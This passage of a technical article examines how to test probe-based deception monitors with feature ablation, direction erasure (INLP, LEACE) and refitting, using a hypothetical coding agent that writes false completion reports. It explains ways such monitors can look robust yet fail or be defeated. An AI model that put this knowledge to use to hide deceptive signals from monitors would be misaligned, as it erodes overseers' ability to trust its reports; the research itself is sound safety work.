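Elastic net adds the L1 and L2 penalties. *Concept Flow Models* (2026), a study of image classifiers that decide using named concepts, recommends elastic net when many concepts feed into one decision. It also notes that earlier work used elastic net to control how many concepts have a real effect.

Lasso and ridge distribute weight differently across duplicate features. Lasso adds the same penalty for each unit of weight, so training puts the weight wherever a unit most reduces the prediction error. Under ridge, the penalty for an extra unit rises with the weight a feature already has, so sharing the weight among duplicates reduces the total penalty.

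Suppose ten features are copies of one another, on when the concept is present and off otherwise. When on, nine have a strength of 1 and the tenth has a strength of 1.1. Suppose also that fitting the data requires a combined contribution of 2, with b = −1 and a decision threshold of 0.5.

| Penalty | Contribution of the strongest copy | Contribution of the other nine | Score, intact | Score, strongest copy zeroed |
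|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 2.00 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Ridge | 0.24 | 1.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

A 10% advantage is enough for lasso to give one copy all the weight. Zeroing that copy flips the lasso probe's decision, although nine intact copies remain. The ridge probe, which had the same model, dictionary and information, barely changes.

This contrast is weaker when each copy has its own noise, because averaging several copies then improves the prediction and lasso keeps more than one. Lasso is most likely to discard a feature when another feature makes it unnecessary. When the model's signal is redundant, a lasso probe can therefore give the spare copies no weight and look fragile as a result.

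The results for GPT-OSS and Gemma match what the penalties alone would produce. A lasso probe with few features should depend on a handful of them, and an elastic net probe with ten times as many should depend less on any one. The models may differ too, but testing that would require training both kinds of probe on both models, with the same number of features. If the lasso probe were the more concentrated one in both models, the concentration would come from the probe. If GPT-OSS were more concentrated under both penalties, Tatsat and Shater's explanation would be much stronger, though the two models' SAEs would still differ.

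The feature labels give another reason for caution. Four of the five leading features in the GPT-OSS tool-need probe have labels about numbers, quantities or measurements, and all five come from the same layer. If the labels are roughly right, zeroing those five removes much of one cue, the presence of numbers, rather than five separate pieces of evidence. The overlap is greater in the Gemma probe that predicts how risky a tool call is, where all five leading features have labels about passwords, logins or accounts. The published ablation covers only the tool-need probes, so how much the risk probe would lose without those five is unknown.

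### The ranking that decides what goes first

Zeroing the "top ten" features requires ranking them, and there are several reasonable ways to do that. Ranking by weight size is common but can mislead. A feature whose activations are usually small needs a large weight to have any effect, so it may rank above a feature that contributes more to the typical score. A feature that is active in one example out of a thousand can also have a huge weight, and deleting it leaves the other 999 scores unchanged. The probe then appears redundant because the deleted feature rarely affects its score.

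Standardising the inputs (subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation σ) makes the weights more comparable. But setting a standardised input to zero puts the feature at its mean, so an intended zero ablation becomes a mean ablation. *Refit the Probe* (2026) raises a related problem for probes that read raw activations. If the activations were standardised for training, an engineer has to divide each of the probe's weights by its σ before removing the probe's direction from the original activations. Otherwise the edit removes a different direction from the one the probe used.

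Ranking features by contribution, meaning the weight times the feature's activation, avoids some of this. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) partly does this with a learned mask that picks out the features contributing most to a probe's score and takes their activations into account. A purely geometric ranking uses only how closely each feature's direction aligns with the probe's. Thirty features passed the mask's cut-off.

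Even a good ranking of single features may not identify the group whose removal does the most damage. The top ten features can all be near-copies of each other, so deleting them removes only one cue. Deleting ten features from ten separate cues might do more harm.

### Whole removal curves

A removal curve shows a probe's performance as an experimenter deletes more and more features. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) measured such curves for probes that recognise actions, such as pushing an object from left to right, in short videos from a dataset with 174 kinds of action. The image model DINOv2 turned the videos into activations, and SAEs with 6,144 features decomposed those. Dokme and Vishwanath trained each probe, zeroed the features with the largest probe weights, and tested the probe again without retraining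 it. As a control, they zeroed the same number of random features.

They did this for a standard SAE and several variants trained to keep their features steadier. Training rewards the temporal variant for having similar features at the same spot in consecutive frames. It rewards the raster variant for having similar features in patches that are neighbours when read row by row, then frame by frame. The table gives accuracy after removing the top features and, in brackets, after removing random ones.

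| Features zeroed | Standard SAE | Temporal variant | Raster variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.1% | 20.2% | 19.3% |
| 10 | 18.1% (19.2%) | 10.9% (20.4%) | 17.8% (19.3%) |
| 50 | 16.3% (19.2%) | 13.4% (20.1%) | 13.3% (19.3%) |
| 100 | 17.4% (19.2%) | 16.1% (19.9%) | 12.8% (18.5%) |
| 500 | 17.3% (18.7%) | 14.1% (17.4%) | 8.5% (14.9%) |

Accuracy of 19% is modest, but guessing among 174 actions would give about 0.6%. With the standard SAE, the probe keeps most of its accuracy after losing its top 50 features, and deleting 50 random features makes no real difference. Dokme and Vishwanath call this moderate redundancy.

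Comparing the variants at a single number of deletions can be misleading. After ten deletions, the temporal variant has lost 9.3 points and the raster variant only 1.5, so the temporal probe looks far more fragile. After a hundred deletions, the order is reversed, because the temporal variant's loss has shrunk to 4.1 points while the raster variant's has grown to 6.5.

A fixed probe can do better with fewer features because some of its weights correct for others. In the earlier example, the false-completion feature also responds to a cheerful tone, and the probe subtracts a tone feature to cancel that response. Here their weights are 3 and −3, and the probe also uses a concealment feature with a weight of 1, which is on in every false report and off in every honest one. Half of the reports in each group are cheerful. The intact probe has an AUROC of 1. Without the false-completion feature,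 the probe still subtracts 3 for a cheerful tone, though there is no response left to cancel, and AUROC falls to 0.75. Deleting the tone feature as well brings it back to 1, because only the concealment feature then affects the ranking.

Dokme and Vishwanath offer a similar explanation for their own results, pointing to interactions between positive and negative weights in a probe with many classes. Because of such interactions, a fixed probe's score can fall by more than the loss of information accounts for. After the first deletion in the example, retraining the probe would have reduced the tone weight to zero and restored a perfect score.

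The comparison between variants favours the conclusion that the special training concentrates the signal, because it uses the version of each variant whose accuracy was most sensitive to ablation. The standard SAE had no such training setting to choose. The temporal variant's large drop after ten deletions is far greater than the 0.3-point variation between random seeds, but the gaps between variants would probably shrink if the versions were chosen without regard to their sensitivity.

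In language models, a fixed probe's accuracy also falls slowly at first and more steeply as more features are removed. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, includes a test that zeroes between 5 and 500 features while keeping the probe fixed. The test trains a separate probe for each class, such as each profession in a set of biographies, then zeroes the features most closely tied to one class. The score is the target probe's accuracy loss minus the average loss of the other probes. Karvonen and colleagues note that zeroing removes a concept's influence completely only if the experimenter has found all the features that represent it.

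Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test on an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Zeroing 50 features hurt the target probe by 9.4 percentage points more than the other probes, and zeroing 500 raised the difference to 34.5 points. An experimenter who stopped at 50 could have concluded that the signal was highly redundant.

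The score for 50 features was also noisy. Across five runs on the same SAE with different seeds, its standard deviation was 23% of its mean. Chanin estimates that two single runs would have to differ by 8.3 points, almost as much as the score itself, for the difference to be meaningful. He advises against using this test to rank SAEs. The ranking changed with the number of features zeroed, and the score for 500 features fell as the SAEs received more training.

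The probes in this test take activations as input, not features, so deleting feature *i* subtracts zᵢdᵢ from the activation and zᵢ(w·dᵢ) from the probe's weighted sum. The SAE's reconstruction misses part of every activation, and replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction would remove that part too. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) describes the usual remedy, adding the missing part back so that the edit changes only the chosen features.

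In the suite's other fixed-probe test, removing features should help. The experimenter trains a probe on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so the probe learns to rely on both. The experimenter then zeroes the features tied to gender and checks whether the unchanged probe gets better at recognising professions in a balanced set. A score of 1 means that the probe regains all the accuracy it lost to the false cue. In the same Gemma SAE, Chanin measured 0.17 after ten deletions and 0.35 after 500. Either redundant features preserved the gender cue that the experimenter wanted to remove, or the deletions also damaged the profession signal.

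The number of features an experimenter has to delete to get the same effect also depends on the dictionary's size. Karvonen and colleagues found that for most SAE designs, deleting the same number of features removed less of the gender cue as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption is the cause.

### One feature at a time in an aircraft classifier

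Deleting single features gives only the first point of a removal curve. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) deleted single features from an image classifier that sorts photographs into 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The sparse autoencoder had 8,192 features and decomposed the classifier's final feature stage, which holds one activation for each of 49 positions in the image. Only an averaging step and the classifier's output layers come after that stage. The experiment tested the classifier, not a separate probe, but so little of the network runs after the deletion that it is close to deleting inputs from a fixed probe.

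Sharma picked eight features by hand, for aircraft parts such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each on the 50 image patches where it was strongest. Zeroing a feature at all 49 positions lowered the correct aircraft's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) by 0.098 on average, compared with 0.000 for a random feature, but did not change any of the model's decisions.

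Blurring the picture had a much larger effect than deleting a feature. When Sharma blurred a three-by-three block of patches around the spot where a feature was strongest, the logit fell by 4.5 and 22% of the decisions changed. Blurring a random block lowered the logit by 1.1 and changed 4.5% of the decisions. The classifier relied on the region around the feature, but no single feature carried most of the information it used there. If the effects of deletions added up, it would take about 46 average deletions to match the blur.

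Sharma concludes that the evidence is spread over many features and positions. The numbers fit that conclusion, but it doesn't establish redundancy, because each feature could supply a small share that no other feature replaces. Testing for redundancy requires deleting features in groups, which Sharma names as future work.

The absence of flips is weak evidence by itself, because most decisions were not close. Deleting a feature reduced the correct aircraft's lead over its closest rival by 0.11 on average. The large blur reduced that lead by 4.9 and still left 78% of decisions unchanged, so most of the leads must have been large. The sample is also a limitation, because Sharma hand-picked features that a person could recognise, and those are not necessarily the ones that most influence the decision.

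### Fair random controls

An ablation might lower performance only because any deletion of the same size would. Random controls test for this, and they sometimes overturn the obvious conclusion. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that in ResNet-50, an image classifier, zeroing the neurons that responded most selectively to one class did less damage than zeroing random neurons. Without the random control, the drop in accuracy would have looked like proof that the selective neurons were especially important.

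In the video results, too, large deletions need to be compared with random deletions of the same size. Removing the top 500 features from the raster variant lowers performance by 10.8 points, while removing 500 random features lowers it by 4.4. For the standard SAE, the corresponding drops are 1.8 and 0.4 points. Because 500 features are 8% of the dictionary, some loss is unsurprising whichever ones are removed.

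When only a few features are deleted, a random control can be too easy to beat. In the video SAEs, 64 of 6,144 features are active on each image patch, so a set of ten random features includes an active one on only about one patch in ten. The chance is higher over a whole clip, which contains thousands of patches. Deleting features that are already at zero changes nothing, which may be why Sharma's random deletions had an average effect of 0.000. Beating such a control shows only that the top features were active.

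Tatsat and Shater report that random ablation had negligible effects, but they give no figures and don't specify where the random features came from. If the features came from the whole dictionary, most would not have been inputs to the probe, and deleting those could not have changed its score. Ablating random features from the probe's own 200 or 2,000 inputs would be a fairer test.

*Decodability is Not Causality* matches the number of deleted features, which is the minimum for a control. In its tests on raw directions, *Refit the Probe* goes further by comparing the probe's direction with random directions along which the activations vary by a similar amount, within 20%. For SAE features, the equivalent would be random features that are active about as often and as strongly as the ones under test. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw may happen to include an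 important feature.

The curve for randomly removed features estimates how well a monitor would withstand scattered accidental losses, while the curve for top features shows how much damage a well-chosen deletion can do. Neither curve shows what happens when a single cause disables many related features at once.

The features themselves need a control too. Dokme and Vishwanath trained an SAE whose decoder directions were random and fixed, so that only the encoder could learn. It explained 58% of the variance in the activations, against 91% for the ordinary SAE, but a probe on its features was almost as accurate (19.6% against 19.7%). *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern with probes limited to a few features. With five features, accuracy was 0.874 for a trained SAE and 0.848 for the best variant with frozen or partly frozen random weights.

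A probe can predict well from a random dictionary, whose features correspond to nothing in particular, and it can spread its weight over many of them. If the removal curves for the random and trained dictionaries matched, the apparent redundancy would reflect the information shared by any large set of overlapping measurements. It would not be evidence that the model holds several copies of the concept.

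## Removing a direction and training the probe again

A fixed probe can fail after a removal even though the activations still contain the concept. Refitting shows whether they do. The edit is the projection from earlier, applied to the probe's own direction *w*:

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

Jiang's *Refit the Probe* uses an activation with only two entries to illustrate the problem. The model writes the same yes-or-no value *y* into both, so h = (y, y). A probe that uses only the first entry has the direction w = (1, 0), and removing that direction leaves h′ = (0, y). The old probe now gives every example the same score, but a new one can read *y* from the second entry without error.

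The edit's effect on a running model depends on which entry the later layers use. If they use the first, the model fails at its task even though *y* is still in the activation, and if they use the second, nothing changes. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs *y*, because the edit never removed *y*. Jiang therefore recommends training the probe again before drawing any conclusion from an ablation.

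With a ridge penalty, the first probe would have split its weight equally between the two copies, giving the direction (1, 1)/√2. Removing that direction leaves (0, 0). So the same activations can look redundant with one probe and fragile with another.

### Removing directions until no linear probe works

If a new probe still works, the engineer can remove its direction too, and keep going. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

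1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors to which it gives a weighted sum of zero. For a concept with two classes, this is the edit shown above.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and remove its direction as well.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Every new direction is at right angles to the earlier ones, so ten rounds on a two-class concept remove ten dimensions.

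Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector. They took the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and labelled the 7,500 words furthest toward each end of it as male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly, as expected, because the labels came from a single direction. After 35 rounds of INLP, accuracy was 49.3%.

The researchers removed ten hand-picked directions, each the difference between the words in a gendered pair. One was the difference between "he" and "she", which had defined the labels. A retrained classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. Other directions also correlate with the labels, and a person choosing word pairs misses most of them.

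After 35 rounds, a small neural network with one hidden layer could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy from vectors on which the linear classifier had failed. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so an engineer who tested only that one would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

INLP can also take many rounds to remove what a better-chosen direction removes in one. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares it with mean projection, which removes the direction between the two classes' average vectors. One projection blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the vector space less. A long INLP run is therefore weak evidence that a model holds many copies of a concept.

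### Erasing a property and watching the model

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test whether a model depends on a property, not just whether a probe can recover it. They erased the property from the activations of BERT, an early language model, passed the edited activations to its word-prediction layer, and measured how often it still predicted the right word.

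As a control, they also deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows four of the six properties they tested.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before (most common class) | Word accuracy, intact | After INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
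| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical dependency | 738 | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe detects both part of speech and phrase starts well above the baseline. Part of speech clearly matters for word prediction, but phrase starts apparently don't, at least this late in the model. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. When more layers follow the edit, they can also compensate for a loss and hide it. The dependency result is hard to interpret, because removing any 738 directions from a model with 768 dimensions destroys its performance.

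Word accuracy is so high here because the input included the word BERT had to predict. When that word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%.

A second control tests whether the erasure removed only the intended property. Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, so losing whatever else INLP had removed had little effect on accuracy. When they did the same with dependency labels, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that INLP had also removed unrelated information.

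Different erasure methods can lead to different conclusions about where a model uses a property. *LEACE* (2023) repeats the part-of-speech experiment at each layer of BERT with 18 word classes. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier still did better than always guessing the most common class. The new method, also called LEACE, removed only 17 dimensions and completely prevented linear classifiers from recovering the word class. The damage was greatest at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The LEACE result is more reliable evidence of where BERT uses the property, because removing hundreds of dimensions can easily damage things other than the target.

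### The refit check on formal tasks

Jiang applied the refit check systematically, using three tasks in which a program can compute the correct label at every position:

- In Parity, the model reads zeros and ones and says whether the number of ones so far is odd.
- In S₃, each token rearranges three objects, and the model tracks which of the six possible orders they are in.
- In Dyck-2, the model reads two kinds of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested, up to a depth of 10.

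The small models had four layers and activations with 128 entries. Jiang used five designs: a Transformer, two versions of Mamba (a network that updates a running state at every token), and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Jiang ran each design on three tasks with four random seeds per task, for a total of 60 runs.

After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original probe's accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. The other two runs were Mamba models on Parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them. On Dyck-2, the Transformer's new probe scored 1.000, like the old one, although applying the same edit while the model ran reduced its task accuracy by nearly a third. That drop in task accuracy alone would have suggested that the information about nesting depth was gone.

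On Parity and S₃, removing one direction seemed to do almost nothing. The main text reports losses of at most 4.9%, but an appendix lists 19% and 32% for two of the small models on Parity, so the exact size of the effect is unclear. Jiang then used INLP to find up to 100 directions and deleted them all from the running model. In nine of the ten combinations of design and task, the model lost between 0.78 and 0.98 of its relative accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions caused a loss of at most 0.04.

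Relative accuracy here means accuracy above chance, so the loss is

(intact accuracy − accuracy after deletion) / (intact accuracy − chance).

A Parity model that was always right and lost 0.89 would be left with an accuracy of about 55%, where guessing gives 50%.

The tenth combination, Mamba on Parity, lost 0.46 on average, with large differences between seeds. In one run, removing only 23 directions with INLP brought a new probe down to 0.514, but the model still solved the task perfectly well. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that the model will fail.

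Jiang repeated the experiment on two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, after fine-tuning them on Parity and Dyck-2. Both models' activations have 768 entries, and Jiang raised the limit to 256 directions.

| Task and model | New probe before erasure | New probe after erasure | Relative accuracy lost | Lost with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
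| Parity, Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck-2, Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Dyck-2, Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

Chance is 0.5 for Parity and about 0.09 for Dyck-2, so a probe could still recover much of the nesting depth after 256 removals. Only 4 of the 16 runs fell to chance within the limit. Jiang therefore treats the measured losses as lower bounds on those that complete erasure would cause.

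The Parity results are more convincing than the Dyck-2 results because random deletions did almost no harm on Parity. On Dyck-2, Pythia lost 0.42 from random deletions, which is unsurprising because 256 directions are a third of the layer. Removing only 32 directions gives a cleaner comparison in the small Transformer, which lost 0.83 on Dyck-2, against 0.04 when the directions were random. The evidence is weaker for the small LSTM, which lost 0.57, against 0.28 for random directions.

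Even on Parity, the control is incomplete because Jiang matched the random subspaces to the INLP subspaces by number of directions, but not by how much the activations vary along them. INLP may pick directions along which the activations vary a lot, and deleting those could harm the model for reasons unrelated to Parity. Results also varied widely across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.35 around Pythia's average loss of 0.71.

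An ablation can also look harmless for technical reasons. In Mamba-130M on Parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so deleting that direction barely changed them. The model lost 0.02% of its relative accuracy, whereas the larger erasure removed most of it. Jiang also warns against reading one vector and editing another. A Mamba block returns its new output and the running total separately, and the activation after the block is their sum. A probe trained on the running total alone uses the activation from one block earlier.

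The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. On Dyck-2, the probe for Mamba-130M was most accurate at the last layer, at 99.0%, but removing its direction there reduced the model's accuracy by only 0.7% in relative terms. The same kind of edit four layers earlier reduced accuracy by 46%. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone would therefore have meant testing the ablation where it does the least damage.

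Jiang's results come from models trained to compute parity, S₃ and Dyck-2, which are formal tasks with an exact label at every position. Deception has no such label, and a language model may not represent it as a single variable. The results are still a strong reason to run the refit check on a deception probe, but they don't predict its outcome.

### Twenty probes for truth

Researchers working on truthfulness had run into the same puzzle three years earlier. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without labels. The probe is given each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and estimates the probability that each answer is true. Training penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1 or are both far from 0. The developers of CCS hoped the probe might eventually reveal what a model believes.

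Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested whether CCS finds a unique direction. He trained twenty CCS probes in sequence, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, on both UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, and GPT-J, a model trained only to predict the next token. Average accuracy declined only slightly over the twenty probes, and least in UnifiedQA, where removing the first direction lowered the accuracy of a retrained CCS probe from 92% to 91%.

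Roger found that twenty probes could each distinguish true statements from false ones. He concluded that there are many truth-like features and that picking out the one that matches the model's beliefs might be hard. But a single edit, removing the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, reduced accuracy to about 50% for both CCS and probes trained with labels.

Collin Burns, one of the developers of CCS, replied that twenty accurate directions need not be twenty different features. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many different planes will separate them. For his purposes, he considered probes equivalent if they sorted statements into the same two groups. He took the result of the single edit as a sign that the model functionally had only one truth-like feature.

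Another of Roger's results fits that explanation. Probes with random, untrained directions averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets, although he could flip the answers of any probe that scored below 50%. Many directions would score well if the clusters were that far apart. The experiments don't settle the disagreement, because they measured each probe's accuracy and not whether the twenty probes made the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter for a monitor because twenty probes that miss the same lies give no more protection than one.

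### How one edit can remove what twenty probes detect

A commenter on Roger's post offered an example that resolves the apparent conflict. Suppose an activation has *n* entries, and each is a slightly noisy copy of the same variable X:

hᵢ = X + εᵢ.

A probe can read X from any single entry, and the entries' directions are all at right angles to each other. Removing the first entry leaves *n* − 1 intact copies of X, so a new probe performs almost as well. Removing twenty entries one at a time, and training a new probe each time, would produce something much like Roger's series of twenty probes.

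Now remove the average direction, (1, 1, …, 1)/√n. This subtracts the mean of all the entries from each one, and entry *i* becomes

h′ᵢ = εᵢ − (average of all the ε's).

X has disappeared from every entry at once. Each entry's direction overlaps a little with the average direction (with 20 entries, their cosine is 1/√20, or about 0.22), and all of the entry's information about X lies in that overlap. This example shows that orthogonal probes can all depend on the same variable, so their readings aren't necessarily independent, although Roger described such probes as "using completely different information".

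Whether a signal is redundant thus depends on what might go wrong. The *n* copies protect a monitor against losing any one entry, or most of them, but not against a change along the direction they share.

A trained probe doesn't find the shared direction because it is trained to separate the classes, and the best direction for that is often a poor one to remove. Suppose *y* is 1 or −1, equally often, and the model writes it into two entries with independent, normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 2 in the second. The best linear probe gives the entries weights of 4 and 1 because the first is less noisy, while the difference between the class averages weights them equally.

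| Direction | AUROC when used as a probe | AUROC of a new probe after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe, (4, 1) | 0.943 | 0.70 |
| Difference of averages, (1, 1) | 0.897 | 0.50 |

Removing the best probe's direction leaves information behind because that direction doesn't match the difference between the class averages. If the noise were a tenth as large in both entries, removing that direction would leave the new probe almost perfect, but removing the difference of averages would still bring it down to 0.50. Unequal noise is enough to produce this pattern, which also appears in Jiang's small models.

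### What LEACE guarantees

Roger's single edit worked for a mathematical reason. *LEACE* proves that when every class has the same average activation, and only then, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess under any loss function that is convex in the prediction, such as the one used in logistic regression.

Half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's average output within a class equals its output on the class's average activation. If the loss is convex, giving every member of the class that output instead of its own prediction can't increase the expected loss. If all the classes have the same average activation, that output is the same for every example, so a constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor.

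Mean projection therefore satisfies the condition for any concept with two classes. LEACE does too, and among all the linear edits that satisfy it, with or without an added constant, it changes the activations least, as measured by the average squared distance. For two classes, its formula simplifies to

h′ = h − δ · [v·(h − μ)] / (v·δ), with v = Σ⁻¹δ.

Here δ is the difference between the class averages, μ is the overall average, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the entries of the activation vary together. The vector *v* points along the best least-squares probe. LEACE uses *v* to estimate how much of the concept an activation contains, then subtracts that amount along δ.

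In the example with unequal noise, LEACE subtracts (4h₁ + h₂)/5 from both entries, and mean projection subtracts (h₁ + h₂)/2. Both remove *y* completely. The average squared change is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for mean projection, because LEACE gives more weight to the less noisy entry and so subtracts less noise. This adjustment is unnecessary when activations have mean zero and uncorrelated entries with variance 1. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that in this case LEACE is the same as a common steering method, which deletes a concept's direction from the activation.

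The theorem changes how to interpret INLP's direction counts. Parity has two classes, so removing one direction would bring a linear probe to chance on Jiang's data. INLP removed about 255 directions from Mamba-130M, and the probe mostly stayed above chance. Jiang interprets this as a sign that wider models hold the target more redundantly. They may, but the count is also high because INLP removes good probe directions instead of the difference between the class averages. If the experiment were repeated with LEACE, which makes a much smaller edit, and the models still failed at Parity, collateral damage would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

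Erasing a concept throughout a running model takes more than one edit, because later layers can recompute it. *LEACE* therefore fits an eraser at the first layer, runs the edited activations through the next layer, fits another eraser there, and so on. Fitting all the erasers on the unedited model and then applying them together may leave the concept readable, since each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

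The paper used this procedure to erase part of speech from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method with the same guarantee against linear probes raised it to 3.24. Two edits can block a probe equally well but damage the model by very different amounts, so a large rise in error after erasure isn't a reliable measure of how much the model needed the concept.

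LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. In the exclusive-or table, both classes have the same average, (0.5, 0.5), before any edit, so LEACE would change nothing and a nonlinear classifier would still identify every case. The LEACE paper conjectures that no edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. Jiang's comparison of linear and nonlinear probes can't show what a nonlinear probe would recover after an erasure, because it used intact activations, where a linear probe was already close to perfect. In that test, a small neural network was at most 0.75 percentage points better than a linear probe at the layers that mattered most.

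*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still have an informative AUROC after the class averages become equal. For example, suppose every honest report scores 0, while 90% of false reports score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression would learn a weight of zero. Yet the score ranks a false report above an honest one 90% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.9. An engineer who checks an erasure only by retraining a logistic regression would miss the remaining signal.

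The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of an edit that can hide gender across biographies from many professions, even though a classifier trained only on the nurses may still recover it. Suppose the invented coding agent's false reports raise a projection by 1 when it is fixing bugs and lower it by 1 when it is writing new code, and both kinds of task are equally common. Across all tasks, false and honest reports have the same average projection, so LEACE has nothing to remove. A probe trained only on the bug fixes would still detect the false reports. Before concluding that a concept is gone, an engineer should train new probes on each kind of task separately, and include at least one nonlinear probe.

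## How a running model responds when a part is removed

Retraining a probe doesn't show how the model itself behaves without the erased part. The invented coding agent kept making false reports after losing its false-completion direction. That direction may have no role in the behaviour, but the result would be the same if a second part of the model could produce the false report alone, or if later layers made up for the loss.

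### Two parts that can each do the job

Suppose two attention heads, A and B, are in an OR arrangement, meaning that either one alone is enough to make the agent write a false report.

| Head A | Head B | False report |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Yes |
| Removed | Intact | Yes |
| Intact | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | No |

Removing both heads stops the false reports completely, but removing either one alone has no effect. An engineer who tests the heads one at a time would therefore conclude that neither matters.

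Running the test in reverse finds both heads. The engineer removes A and B, then restores one of them, and restoring either brings back the false reports. The reverse test fails when the model needs both heads at once, because restoring only one has no effect. In that case, removing either head from the intact model does stop the behaviour, so an engineer needs both tests to detect both arrangements.

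Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A model with 144 attention heads has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. An engineer who already suspects A can run fewer tests by keeping A removed and then removing each of the other 143 heads in turn. With A gone, removing B shows B's full effect. But A showed no effect in the single tests, so the engineer needs some other reason to suspect it.

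In the table, B works the same way whether or not A is there, but in a real model, removing one part can change the output of later parts.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues described such a case in 2022 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. They studied sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave a book to", which should continue with "Anna". Some attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with averages, other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more. A few "negative" name movers, which normally lower the name's logit, lowered it less.

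In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a small network of neurons that processes each token position separately. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer or one MLP with its output on other prompts, and recorded the change in the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token.

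They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit, with all other outputs fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when the layer is removed and the later layers run on the altered activation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect because later layers offset part of the loss. Without this compensation, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, since losing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

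Compensation was strongest when a middle layer was removed, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. If such a layer directly adds 2.0 to the logit, removing it lowers the logit by only about 0.6. Some of the compensation came from a later attention layer that began to contribute more. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top token's logit but lowered it less after the removal. The MLPs' share of the compensation grew with the depth of the removed layer, and at layer 23 they provided nearly all of it.

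Wang's group suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues consider this disproved, because Chinchilla 7B compensates for removed parts even though it was trained without dropout. Their result shows that a model can learn to compensate without dropout, but dropout may still have contributed in GPT-2 Small.

A toy model in *The Hydra Effect* shows how two mechanisms can hide the effect of an ablation. An early part outputs x, which normally equals the input u. A later part adds f, so the final output is y = x + f.

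| Mechanism | f when intact | f after setting x to 0 | Final output, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure: f = −x | −u | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, otherwise f = u | 0 | u | u |

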